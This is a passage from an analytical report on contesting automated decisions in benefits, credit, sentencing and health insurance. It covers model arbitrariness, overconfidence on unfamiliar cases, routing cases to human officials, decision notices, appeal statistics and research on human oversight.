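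Both methods examine one person at a time, usually someone already in the data. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) checks whole groups, including people who have not applied yet. It searches for the largest group, defined by limits on each fact, in which nobody has recourse. The proof relies on Farkas' lemma. If no solution satisfies a set of linear inequalities, one can multiply them by non-negative weights and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. Here the inequalities describe a member of the group who makes a possible change and gets approved, so a contradiction proves that there is no such person. The method works only for linear models, which add up a weighted score.

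Their comparison with simpler checks is good evidence for using invented applicants. They divided the FICO data into 155 groups and found that everyone had recourse in 54.2% of them. Checking only the people in the training data put this share at 91.6%, because it missed people without recourse in more than a third of the groups. Checking 100 invented people drawn at random from each group missed them in only 12.3% of groups.

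Lawless and colleagues also examined a risk score that Pennsylvania developed for sentencing, which adds up points for 37 features and counts a total under five as low risk. They allowed everything except age and gender to change, and found two groups that could never count as low risk, however clean their record. Cheon and colleagues describe the finding more strongly, saying the score predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend. Third parties had periodically examined the score without noticing the problem. Lawless and colleagues found it without any data about defendants, because the scoring rules were public.

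In benefits, a refusal that the applicant can't change is often correct. A 40-year-old can't do anything to get a retirement pension, and that is how the law is meant to work. The check therefore gives the agency a list of groups to compare with the law, not proof that anyone in them was wrongly refused. A refusal can also be wrong even when the applicant has recourse. Huang and Grote point out that recourse changes a future decision, while contesting a refusal is meant to change a past one. The mortgage applicant with an outdated debt figure might get approved next year by paying off more debt, but she may have qualified already.

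The agency could adapt the check to consider evidence instead of effort by listing the facts that a truthful applicant could add or correct and testing whether any of them would change the result. The method of Cheon and colleagues allows this because the tester specifies which inputs may change. If Telangana's software has no field for a vehicle's condition, nothing the family with the wrecked van could submit would change the result, so they would need an official.

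### Retraining the model to see whether a result holds

A model's answer about someone can also depend on which past cases happened to be in its training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this by drawing many new training sets at random from the original, with some past cases appearing several times in a set and others not at all. They train a model on each set in the same way and compare the models' answers about the same person.

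The measure of agreement is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, give the same answer. Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If a models approve the person and b refuse, then ab of those pairs disagree. The share of pairs that agree is therefore:

1 − 2ab/(n(n − 1))

With 100 models, a split of 52 against 48 gives an agreement of 1 − 4,992/9,900, or 0.50. This is about the lowest possible value, so the decision is effectively a coin toss. A split of 95 against 5 gives 1 − 950/9,900, or 0.90. If 30 models approve and 70 refuse, agreement is only 0.58.

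Low agreement can be common. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on data about American defendants from a system called COMPAS. For about half of the people in the test, agreement was below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two similarly accurate models for a selective American university, using slightly different historical data. The models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Many of those applicants may have moved by only one tenth, so the figure is a weaker guide to how many outcomes would differ.

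High agreement among the models is weaker evidence than low agreement because, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, the models can all agree and all be wrong. If Syed Ali's file lists a stranger's car, every retrained model will use the same false entry and produce the same result. Retraining also can't supply a fact that is missing from the file. If the software only compares income with a fixed limit, there is no model to retrain.

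### Confident mistakes about unfamiliar people

Models can be especially misleading about people unlike anyone in their training data. Suppose the agency uses a model to estimate the chance that a household has undeclared income. The training data covers households of one to six people, and in it the chance rises with household size. In logistic regression, a standard method, each extra person adds a fixed amount to a score s, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the score is 0.6 times the household size, minus 3, the probability is 23% for three people and 65% for six.

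For 13 people, the size of Bismillah Bee's household, the probability is 99%. The training data has no households that large, so the formula extends the line it fitted to smaller ones. But 13 people sharing three rooms are more likely to be poor than to be hiding money. Retraining on resampled households would do little to expose the mistake, because those households would also be small and nearly every model would extend a similar line.

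Neural networks have the same weakness. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a common type of network is almost always highly confident about inputs far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that these networks divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a linear formula in each. Far enough from the training data in any direction, the formula stops changing, so the score can keep growing with distance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that real inputs have limits, which stops confidence from becoming arbitrarily high. But in the household example, 13 people were enough to reach 99% confidence.

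There are partial remedies. Hein and colleagues train the network to be less confident about inputs far from the training data. The 2023 paper adds an extra category, meaning in effect "none of these", which becomes the most likely answer as inputs become less familiar. A simpler method is to record the range of values for each fact in the training data and refer anyone who falls outside a range to an official.

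All of these remedies work only if the person looks unusual in the data, and many exceptions don't. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, describe several ways exceptions arise. The data may include too few similar people, or the model may be too simple to capture a real pattern. An organisation may use a model on a different population from the one it was trained on. Or the data may lack the relevant fact, so two kinds of people look identical and the model treats them alike. The vegan patient with thalassemia is an exception of this last kind. His record looks like a typical vegan's, so nothing in it would make the model uncertain about him.

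### Deciding which cases go to an official

Uncertainty is still a useful trigger, provided it isn't the only one. Cooper and colleagues let their software abstain, or give no answer, when agreement across retrained models falls below a chosen level. They set that level at 0.75, which requires at least 86 of 100 models to agree. On Old Adult, a standard test dataset, individual models misclassified 17% of people on average. With abstention, the error rate fell to 8% among the people for whom the software gave an answer. Among the rest, it would have been close to 40%.

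Abstention can leave many people without an automated decision, however. On the COMPAS data, almost half of the people fell below the 0.75 threshold. Combining models before measuring their agreement reduced abstentions, but on Old Adult the error rate then rose to 14%. Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. On Old Adult, it affected men more often than women. In a benefits office, the group with more abstentions would wait longer for a decision. Cooper and colleagues think this is arguably better than giving that group more arbitrary answers.

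Fixed triggers send a case to staff however confident the model is. Obvious triggers include conflicting records and a match between names that are similar but not identical. Another is a severe consequence, such as a refusal that would leave a household with no income. It is easy to check afterwards whether a fixed trigger worked. But someone has to think of each trigger in advance, and managers may weaken one that produces too much work, much as HMRC postponed its payroll check.

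Staff can catch some of the cases that the triggers miss. A caseworker may notice during a telephone call that an applicant hasn't understood a question, and ask for the case to go to an official. This works only if staff have some contact with applicants before the decision. A fully automated process has no caseworker to notice such problems, so the agency would need to let telephone staff, social workers and charities refer cases.

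The most cautious arrangement is to automate approvals but not refusals. Most successful applicants then get their money quickly, and an official considers everyone else. But few people complain about a wrong approval, and some may later have to repay money they have spent. If the software awards less than the person claimed, the approval is also partly a refusal, so those cases should go to an official too.

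The invented agency currently sends none of its 20,000 refusals to staff. The table shows what it might find if it did, assuming that each case takes an hour and that the wrong refusals divide between the rows as shown.

| Refusals sent to an official | Number | Wrong refusals among them | Staff hours per wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained models disagree | 3,000 | 900 | 3.3 |
| Records conflict (further cases) | 2,000 | 300 | 6.7 |
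| All the rest | 15,000 | 800 | 18.8 |

The two triggers would bring 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong refusals to an official for a quarter of the work of examining every refusal. To reach the other 800, the agency would need to examine every refusal, which would take about 12 full-time staff. If an hour of an official's time costs £30, each wrong refusal in the last row costs about £560 to reach, which may well be less than the family would lose in benefits. These figures don't measure whether the officials would then make the right decision, and the agency could learn how many errors the triggers miss only by auditing a sample of the cases they don't select.

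Routing a case to a person can also remove the applicant's right to human review under data protection law, because that right does not apply when a human was properly involved in the decision. An agency that routes cases in good faith should offer the review anyway.

### Hardship clauses and the right to be an exception

A hardship clause allows officials to depart from a rule when applying it strictly would cause harm out of proportion to its purpose. With such a clause, an official in Telangana could approve the family with the wrecked van.

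Software can't apply the clause by itself, because the clause is meant for circumstances that nobody managed to list. But the application form can include a question about whether anything about the household would make the usual rules unfair, and the software can send an official every case where the applicant answers it. Officials also need to feel free to use the clause. If each exception requires a senior manager's signature, they will probably make very few.

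Courts have sometimes insisted on this kind of consideration. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. Cen and Raghavan want to extend the idea to data-driven decisions. They argue that people have a right to be an exception, which means that an organisation should not presume that its model suits the person it is deciding about. Before making a harmful decision based on the model, it must take enough care to rule out the possibility that the person is an exception. The care required depends on how serious the harm would be.

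Cen and Raghavan propose judging this by three factors: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualisation is the extent to which the decision takes account of the person's own circumstances. It can't remove all uncertainty. More information can reduce the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, but the rest comes from events that nobody could predict at the time, such as whether a student will find a good tutor after admission. The more harm a decision would do, the more certain the organisation must be, and some decisions are too harmful to base on any prediction. They give the example of confining a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder.

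This distinction is useful in benefits decisions. Whether a household owns a car or earns less than the limit is already a fact, and an official can usually find out by asking. An agency therefore has little excuse for refusing someone because it is unsure of such facts. A lender is in a harder position because nobody can know for sure whether a borrower will repay.

A correct decision can still violate the right, as it would if an organisation decided prison sentences by tossing a coin. An organisation can also respect the right and still make mistakes, so people can't overturn a decision just by calling themselves exceptions. Someone who contests a decision would first have to show that the organisation had neglected one of the factors. The organisation could reply that doing better would take significant resources or cause disproportionate harm to others. The person could then propose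 a workable alternative.

Cen and Raghavan want to move more of the burden of proof to organisations. They criticise the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, whose sentencing had involved a secret risk score, argued that the score infringed his right to an individualised sentence. The court answered that using gender made the score more accurate, and that he could have denied or explained the information about him. But a score that is accurate on average across many people can still be wrong about Loomis.

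Cen and Raghavan do not say how to measure harm or how much certainty a given harm requires, and an organisation could satisfy such a vague standard with a well-written document. It is also hard to rule out an exception when the fact that defines it is not in the file. For serious refusals, the only convincing way is to ask the person, which in practice means automating approvals but not refusals.

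### Whether exceptions are fair

Exceptions can be unfair. An applicant who writes well or has help from a charity is more likely to persuade an official that the usual rule shouldn't apply. Another applicant in the same position may say nothing and be refused. Officials may also be more sympathetic to people like themselves. Using software to apply the same rule to everyone at least avoids these differences in treatment.

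Lee and colleagues' summary of earlier research shows mixed evidence on discretion. Under a bail reform in Kentucky, judges received a recommendation based on a risk score and could depart from it. Albright found that they imposed harsher conditions than recommended more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues found the opposite effect among staff who screen child welfare reports. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and staff judgment reduced it to 9%.

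But strict rules don't necessarily remove discretion. American legislatures introduced mandatory minimum sentences partly to make sentencing more consistent. According to Cen and Raghavan, this moved power from judges to prosecutors, who could choose charges that carried long sentences to obtain guilty pleas. Some juries refused to convict murderers when a conviction meant an automatic death sentence. These choices were harder to see than a judge's written reasons. Statistical models don't guarantee equal treatment either, if the answer for a quarter of people depends on which past cases were in the training data.

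Equal treatment also means treating people alike only if they are alike in the ways that matter. A family with a wrecked van has more in common with a family that has no vehicle than with one that drives to work, so refusing it because it owns a vehicle doesn't treat it equally in any useful sense. This argument justifies having exceptions, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who gets them.

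Good design can address part of that complaint. If triggers send cases to officials automatically, people don't have to argue for a review, and a simple question on the form is easier to answer than a persuasive letter is to write. Allowing officials to depart from a rule only in the applicant's favour would prevent the harsher treatment seen in Kentucky, although officials could still be more lenient to some groups than others. When an official makes an exception for the family with the van, the agency can search for other households with a vehicle that no longer runs and treat them the same way. It can also compare how often applicants with and without a representative receive exceptions. If the difference is large, the agency should review the refusals of applicants who had no representative.

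## Telling people about a decision and receiving their complaints

Even if the hypothetical agency sent its doubtful refusals to an official, 800 of its 2,000 wrong refusals would remain. It could learn about those only from an audit or from the people affected, but most people never challenge a decision that goes against them.

### The steps before a complaint

Before people can complain about a decision, they have to learn of it, suspect that it is wrong, know whom to ask, and have the time and nerve to ask. The legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat summed up the process as "naming, blaming, claiming", in which people recognise that something has harmed them, hold someone responsible, and then demand a remedy.

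Automation can make harm hard to recognise. A parent notices when child benefit stops arriving, but a job applicant who hears nothing may not know that software rejected her, or even that anyone made a decision. Assigning blame is difficult when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, as in the SCHUFA case.

Challenging a decision takes effort. HMRC sent Simon Pilbrow a 12-page form, and Bismillah Bee needed a charity's help to trace the owner of a car she had never seen. It can also feel risky, because a benefit claimant may worry that a complaint will prompt the agency to investigate her other benefits, and a driver may not want to annoy the platform that gives him work.

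Researchers who study public services use the term "administrative burden" for the time, paperwork and worry of dealing with an organisation. The same form is a bigger burden for people who are ill, work long shifts or read the language poorly, and they often need the benefit most. American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that four in ten insured adults with a chronic condition call prior authorization their biggest health care burden apart from cost.

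The table follows the people whom the invented agency wrongly refuses. The numbers are assumptions.

| Step | People remaining |
|---|---|
| The agency wrongly refuses them | 2,000 |
| They read and understand the letter | 1,600 |
| They suspect that the refusal is wrong | 800 |
| They find out how to challenge it | 600 |
| They ask for a review | 300 |

Only 15% ask. The agency could double that number by making the request so easy that all 600 people who know how to ask do so. It could also double it by writing a letter clear enough that all 1,600 people who understand it see the mistake, even if the later steps stayed as hard as they are now. Organisations that want more complaints tend to work on the form, which doesn't help people who believe the letter and so don't see the mistake.

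### How few people appeal

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare. Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, which mainly serves older people. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those (about 380,000) at least in part. Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million or so denials.

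KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The number of appeals is unknown because the insurers had to publish only percentages.

The 2025 figures leave out smaller insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment, so we cannot conclude that denials rose and reversals fell. The weighting gives a lot of influence to UnitedHealth, which has many members, receives relatively few requests and denies a high share of them. The figures also combine denials by people and by software. Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but they do not report which denials it produced.

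### Denials that nobody appealed

The people who appeal are not a random selection. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal when the patient's records are strong, and a patient who suspects that the insurer is right may not bother. Applying the 80.7% to all 4.1 million denials in 2024 would therefore probably overstate the number of mistakes, at about 3.3 million.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The US health department's inspectors estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Applied to the 4.1 million denials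 in 2024, that rate would mean about 530,000 mistakes. By contrast, the same office had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016.

The 13% is not the true figure for 2024 either, because it comes from one week and reviewers who work from the file can miss a patient who qualified but whose doctor had not sent the right records. The reversals may also include some denials that were correct. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that losing there would hurt a plan's quality rating, so an insurer may prefer to reverse the denial.

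Appeal rates and success rates also vary by type of care. KFF reports that patients appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals and won 36% of those appeals. For skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay, they appealed only 18% of denials but won 95% of the appeals. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that the success rate for nursing facilities raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. The concern is surely justified, because insurers are unlikely to have made nearly all their mistakes in the cases that patients appealed. But only reviewing the other denials could show how many were wrong.

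### What a notice has to contain

A person can contest a decision only if the notice includes details they can check. In its draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO, the UK regulator, says that an organisation must explain the particular decision and that general information from a privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should cover the factors that contributed to the decision, whether profiling was involved and whether another organisation's data influenced it. When giving the decision, the organisation should also explain how to challenge it.

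The table applies this to a family that the invented agency refuses because of a car.

| Part of the notice | Hard to contest | Possible to contest |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Our records show that you are not eligible" | A silver hatchback, with its registration number, recorded as the family's since March |
| Source | "Information from other agencies" | The vehicle register, searched on 3 May by name and district |
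| Reason | "You do not meet the criteria" | Families with a four-wheeled vehicle do not qualify; the agency found no other obstacle |
| Deadline | None given | The last date for a reply, and what to do if it has passed |
| Route | A general telephone number | The review team's telephone number and address, and where to get free advice |

With the notice on the right, Bee could have said at once that the car was not hers. She would also have known whether the agency doubted her income, instead of finding out after she had disproved the first reason. The notice leaves out the name on the register to protect the other person's privacy. Most people can tell from the registration number and a description that a car is not theirs.

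The notice should list what the agency did not consider, such as whether the vehicle runs, and include an open question, so that people report missing facts too. The ICO says people must have the chance to supply information that the organisation missed.

Reasons can also be specific but false. In the 2019 sample, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers had denied some requests because documents were supposedly missing, when the medical records already in the file were sufficient. A federal rule now requires insurers to justify any denial, according to Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm. When an insurer cites missing documents, a doctor can dispute that reason only if the doctor knows which documents the insurer had, so a useful notice would list them.

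Organisations object that detailed notices help people to cheat. The objection has some force when a notice would reveal the exact signals that a fraud model uses. It is much weaker when the notice shows a person's own record, since someone who has never owned a car gains no unfair advantage from learning that the agency has recorded them as owning one. The ICO warns that unclear notices lead people to challenge decisions unnecessarily, which creates work for the organisation.

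### Explanations for trying again and explanations for objecting

A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It helps her work out what to change to get a loan, but it is less useful if she thinks the bank made a mistake.

One difficulty with telling people what would have changed a decision is that many such statements are true at once. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience. It would also have accepted him if he were white. The employer has an obvious interest in mentioning only the experience. Explanations meant to help people with future applications focus on things they can change, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't.

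Checking every possibility takes a lot of work, because a model might reject someone only for a combination of characteristics. Changing an applicant's race alone or sex alone might not alter the decision, even if changing both would. For n characteristics with two values each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible changes to test, or 31 for five characteristics.

Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find errors in a person's records. The mortgage applicant with the outdated debt figure would notice the error only if the explanation happened to mention her debts, so showing her the record works better.

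Freiesleben and colleagues prove a more general limit on what explanations can show. Suppose a bank refuses someone who earns £20,000 but would approve an otherwise identical person who earns £20,100. If two people that similar ought to get the same decision, the bank must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the second person, in which case neither should get the loan. The researchers reach similar conclusions about two other common methods: LIME, which estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the score, and Anchors, which finds a set of facts that is enough to fix the result. An explanation that conflicts with common sense shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere among similar people, which is true of most models.

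A complaints department can still use such explanations. An odd one may be enough to trigger a review, though the applicant will need better evidence to win it.

Freiesleben and colleagues and Huang and Grote make similar proposals to let people try the system with different facts. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes this as a right to test a decision without seeing how the software works. If a woman can prove that her record is wrong, and the system approves her once she enters the correct facts, the organisation can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. Like any rerun, the test doesn't account for facts missing from the system, so people must also be able to submit other kinds of evidence.

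Someone with unlimited attempts at such tests could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it, so Huang and Grote suggest a fixed number of queries and a caseworker who helps people choose them. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. He knew about his condition but might not have realised that it mattered for the test. A caseworker could have suggested checking whether a different test result would have got him an interview.

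Stewart offers some evidence that access to information helps people challenge algorithmic decisions. He collected 168 legal cases from 19 countries, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. He warns that selection almost certainly accounts for much of this difference. Strong cases attract good lawyers, who are better at obtaining evidence, and weak ones rarely reach a court. Stewart also classified all the cases himself, and counted access as partial if the challengers could make specific claims about how the system behaved. People with a strong case can usually do that, so his measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

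Even an excellent notice would not have helped the applicants in one of his examples. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The pattern was visible only in the results for many applicants, so no rejected teacher could have found it in her own letter.

European law may already give people some of this. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the CJEU's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet* (C-203/22) when discussing the view that Article 22 of the GDPR supports a right to an explanation, which should help people contest decisions. They argue that this right could extend to testing how different facts would change the decision and learning how uncertain the model was. That is their interpretation, and companies will probably object that it exposes trade secrets.

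### Channels, deadlines and help

The ICO notes that people who challenge a decision often exercise several rights at once, by giving their side, asking for human review and contesting the result. An organisation should therefore not reject a complaint because it has the wrong title or make people choose between forms. The simplest rule is to treat any message disputing a decision as a request for review, whether it comes by telephone, letter or email.

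Under the UK rules, an organisation must act on the request within a month, with up to two more months if it is complex. The deadline for the person to make the request is harder to choose. A short deadline lets the agency close its files, but it excludes people who were in hospital or needed an appointment with an adviser. The invented agency could count from the day the letter arrived and accept late requests when there is a good reason. It loses little by doing so, because a wrong refusal is still wrong months later.

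The agency can also take some steps on the person's behalf. In Medicare Advantage, the automatic transfer to an independent reviewer spares patients from filing a second appeal. Two other kinds of American insurance, Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplace, have no such transfer, and insurers there overturned only 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025. According to KFF, federal inspectors have suggested that insurers look more carefully the first time when they expect an outside check. The patients and treatments also differ between these programmes, so the transfer may explain only part of the gap.

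### Payment during the review

A right to review is less useful to someone who can't wait for the result. Suppose the invented agency stops a benefit of £100 a week and takes four weeks to review the case. If the claimant is eligible, she gets £400 late, perhaps after falling behind with the rent. If the agency instead keeps paying during the review and she is ineligible, it overpays £400, some of which it may recover.

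Whether an agency should stop payments first or keep paying depends partly on how often it is right. In 2025, most of the matches HMRC investigated turned out to involve eligible families. An agency with that record will hurt more eligible families than it catches ineligible ones if it stops payments first. Even an agency that is usually right might decide to keep paying, because a month without money can harm a poor family more than an overpayment harms the agency.

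If payments continue during a review, some people will ask for one only to delay the end of their payments, and ineligible claimants may end up with debts they can't repay. The agency can reduce both problems by reviewing these cases quickly, telling people that they may have to repay the money, and letting them decline the payments.

New applicants have no existing payment to continue during a review. The agency could pay them provisionally, but it would have less evidence that they qualify than it has for existing claimants. Putting urgent cases first would be cheaper. In 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers had 14 days to decide a standard request for treatment and 72 hours to decide an urgent one, and the same division would suit reviews. Even short delays can matter. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay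 a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

### Complaints answered by chatbots

Many organisations now use software to receive complaints as well as to make decisions. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026), a consumer advocate describes what happened to Amy Pollick after hackers emptied her PayPal account. A chatbot told her that it couldn't process her request and asked if she wanted to speak to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the question.

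Several American states have passed laws on human decision-makers, but according to Elliott they apply only to decisions that the law treats as significant.

| State | What the law requires | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| California (health insurance) | A licensed human provider must decide before a plan denies care | 2025 |
| Georgia (health insurance) | A human must review and approve each denial | 2027 |
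| Colorado | People may request review by a trained person who can overturn a consequential decision | January 2027 |
| California (privacy rules) | Businesses must let people opt out of significant automated decisions, or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn them | 2027 |

Utah has also passed a law on health insurance. The laws in California and Georgia concern human involvement before a denial, while Colorado's gives a right to review afterwards. None of these laws would have helped Pollick, who had lost $125 to thieves and was not disputing a decision about credit, work or health. In 2024 the White House promised that a federal agency would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the agency never proposed the rule.

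California's privacy rules let a company offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. Elliott calls this a loophole, which seems too harsh. Someone who has already been refused probably has more use for an appeal than for an opt-out, provided the appeal is genuine.

Chatbots are useful for taking complaints because they work at night, can handle many languages, and could help people who struggle with forms explain what is wrong. They become a problem when they also control access to the reviewer. An agency that uses a chatbot should log the complaint at the first message, so that it meets the deadline and appears in the complaint figures even if the conversation fails or the person gives up. The agency should also transfer anyone who asks for a person, and never let the chatbot reject a complaint as unfounded, because that would be another automated decision about someone who is objecting to the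 first.

### Whether easy complaints bring weak ones

Managers often fear that if complaining is easy, people with nothing to lose will complain and reviewers will have less time for those with a good case. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that answering everyone who submits new evidence could be expensive.

The Medicare Advantage figures give limited support to this fear. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. If the extra appeals had been mostly weak, the share overturned should have fallen noticeably. Comparing companies gives a similar result. Members of CVS Health's plans appealed 19.9% of denials, the highest share KFF found, and CVS overturned more than 90% of those, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. Kaiser's members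 appealed only 1.6%, and Kaiser overturned about half of those. But CVS may simply have made more mistakes in its initial decisions. All these appeals also took some effort, so we can't tell from them what would happen if software wrote a plausible appeal for anyone in seconds.

An agency can afford to review a modest number of weak complaints. Suppose an easier route brings the invented agency 1,000 more requests, 200 of them from people it wrongly refused. If each review takes an hour and costs £30, the agency spends £150 for each wrongly refused person it reaches. If it reviewed refusals at random instead, one in ten would be wrong, and it would spend £300 per person. The extra complaints are therefore a better use of reviewers' time than random checks as long as more than one in ten is justified.

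If the agency receives more complaints than it can handle, it should try sorting them before restricting them. Staff can correct an obvious mismatch in minutes and spend the time saved on harder cases. They should be wary of sorting by how persuasive a complaint sounds, because that favours people with a representative. A wrongly refused family may manage to send only a two-line message saying that the car belongs to somebody else.

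## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Human review of a complaint is useful only if the reviewer can tell a wrong decision from a right one. Many laws are written as if reviewers can. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that rely on this ability, and concluded that most of the evidence suggests people lack it.

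### Green's case against human oversight

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it, although they generally expect someone who can overrule the software, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

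Green argues that human review does not reliably produce better decisions. People who can overrule an algorithm often reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. Explaining how the algorithm works can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Training and explicit instructions to check the software do not eliminate automation bias either. Some people fail to act because the software raised no alarm, and others follow its advice even though the evidence contradicts it. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

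Part of the problem is the job itself. Organisations usually adopt software because they expect it to do a task better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the results. Green thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

Green also thinks that oversight rules do harm by making bad software look safe and shifting the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" detective work. Green holds the police leadership and the vendors responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

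Most of these criticisms concern human involvement, but Green extends them to human review, which 12 of the laws in his survey let people request. He objects that it can be slow and that it puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm. He also argues, based on experiments, that reviewers usually make things worse when they overrule the software.

### The early experiments

Some of those experiments are Green's own work with Yiling Chen. They concern American courts, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and may see a score that estimates the risk of a new arrest or a missed hearing. In 2019 Green and Chen compared people who predicted defendants' behaviour with an algorithm's help to people who had no help. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that the help made predictions more accurate,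 but they were still significantly worse than the algorithm's own, so on average participants would have done better to copy its answer. Participants with help also wrongly considered fewer defendants risky, both Black and white, but among high-risk defendants the effect of the help differed by race.

In 2021 Green and Chen reported that seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Similarly, a benefits official who sees a high fraud score might pay less attention to hardship.

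In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied which recommendations people correct. Their 292 online participants had to make a prediction and could take a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate participant. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised this by seven percentage points. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and having the option made decisions less accurate overall.

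That result is worrying for anyone who has received a badly wrong decision, because people tended to leave the worst mistakes uncorrected. But the participants were not officials, and they had no applicant to tell them what the algorithm had missed.

### Experienced staff and real cases

Evidence from real workplaces is less consistent. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. They see its assessment first, then click one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). This suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it, because staff who checked every case carefully would also agree often if the tool rated most prisoners as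 low risk and was usually right about them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though, according to Lee and colleagues, they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The staff had the details of the call about the child as well as the score, so they could notice when the two didn't fit.

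Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on admissions officers with the two similarly accurate models they had built for a selective American university. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models scored 14,305 applicants differently, although in 45% of these cases the scores were only one tenth of the ranking apart. The university admitted applicants 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

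If the officers had simply followed the score, the higher score would have helped applicants much more. But the university admitted only about 4% of this group, so even 0.42 percentage points is about a tenth of an applicant's chance of admission, and the data are compatible with an effect of about a quarter of that chance. The experiment also can't show that officers catch errors, because they may have ignored the score altogether and admissions decisions have no agreed right answer to check theirs against. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off, so the result might differ in an office that expects staff to justify every departure from the software.

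Training may help reviewers catch mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had also attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

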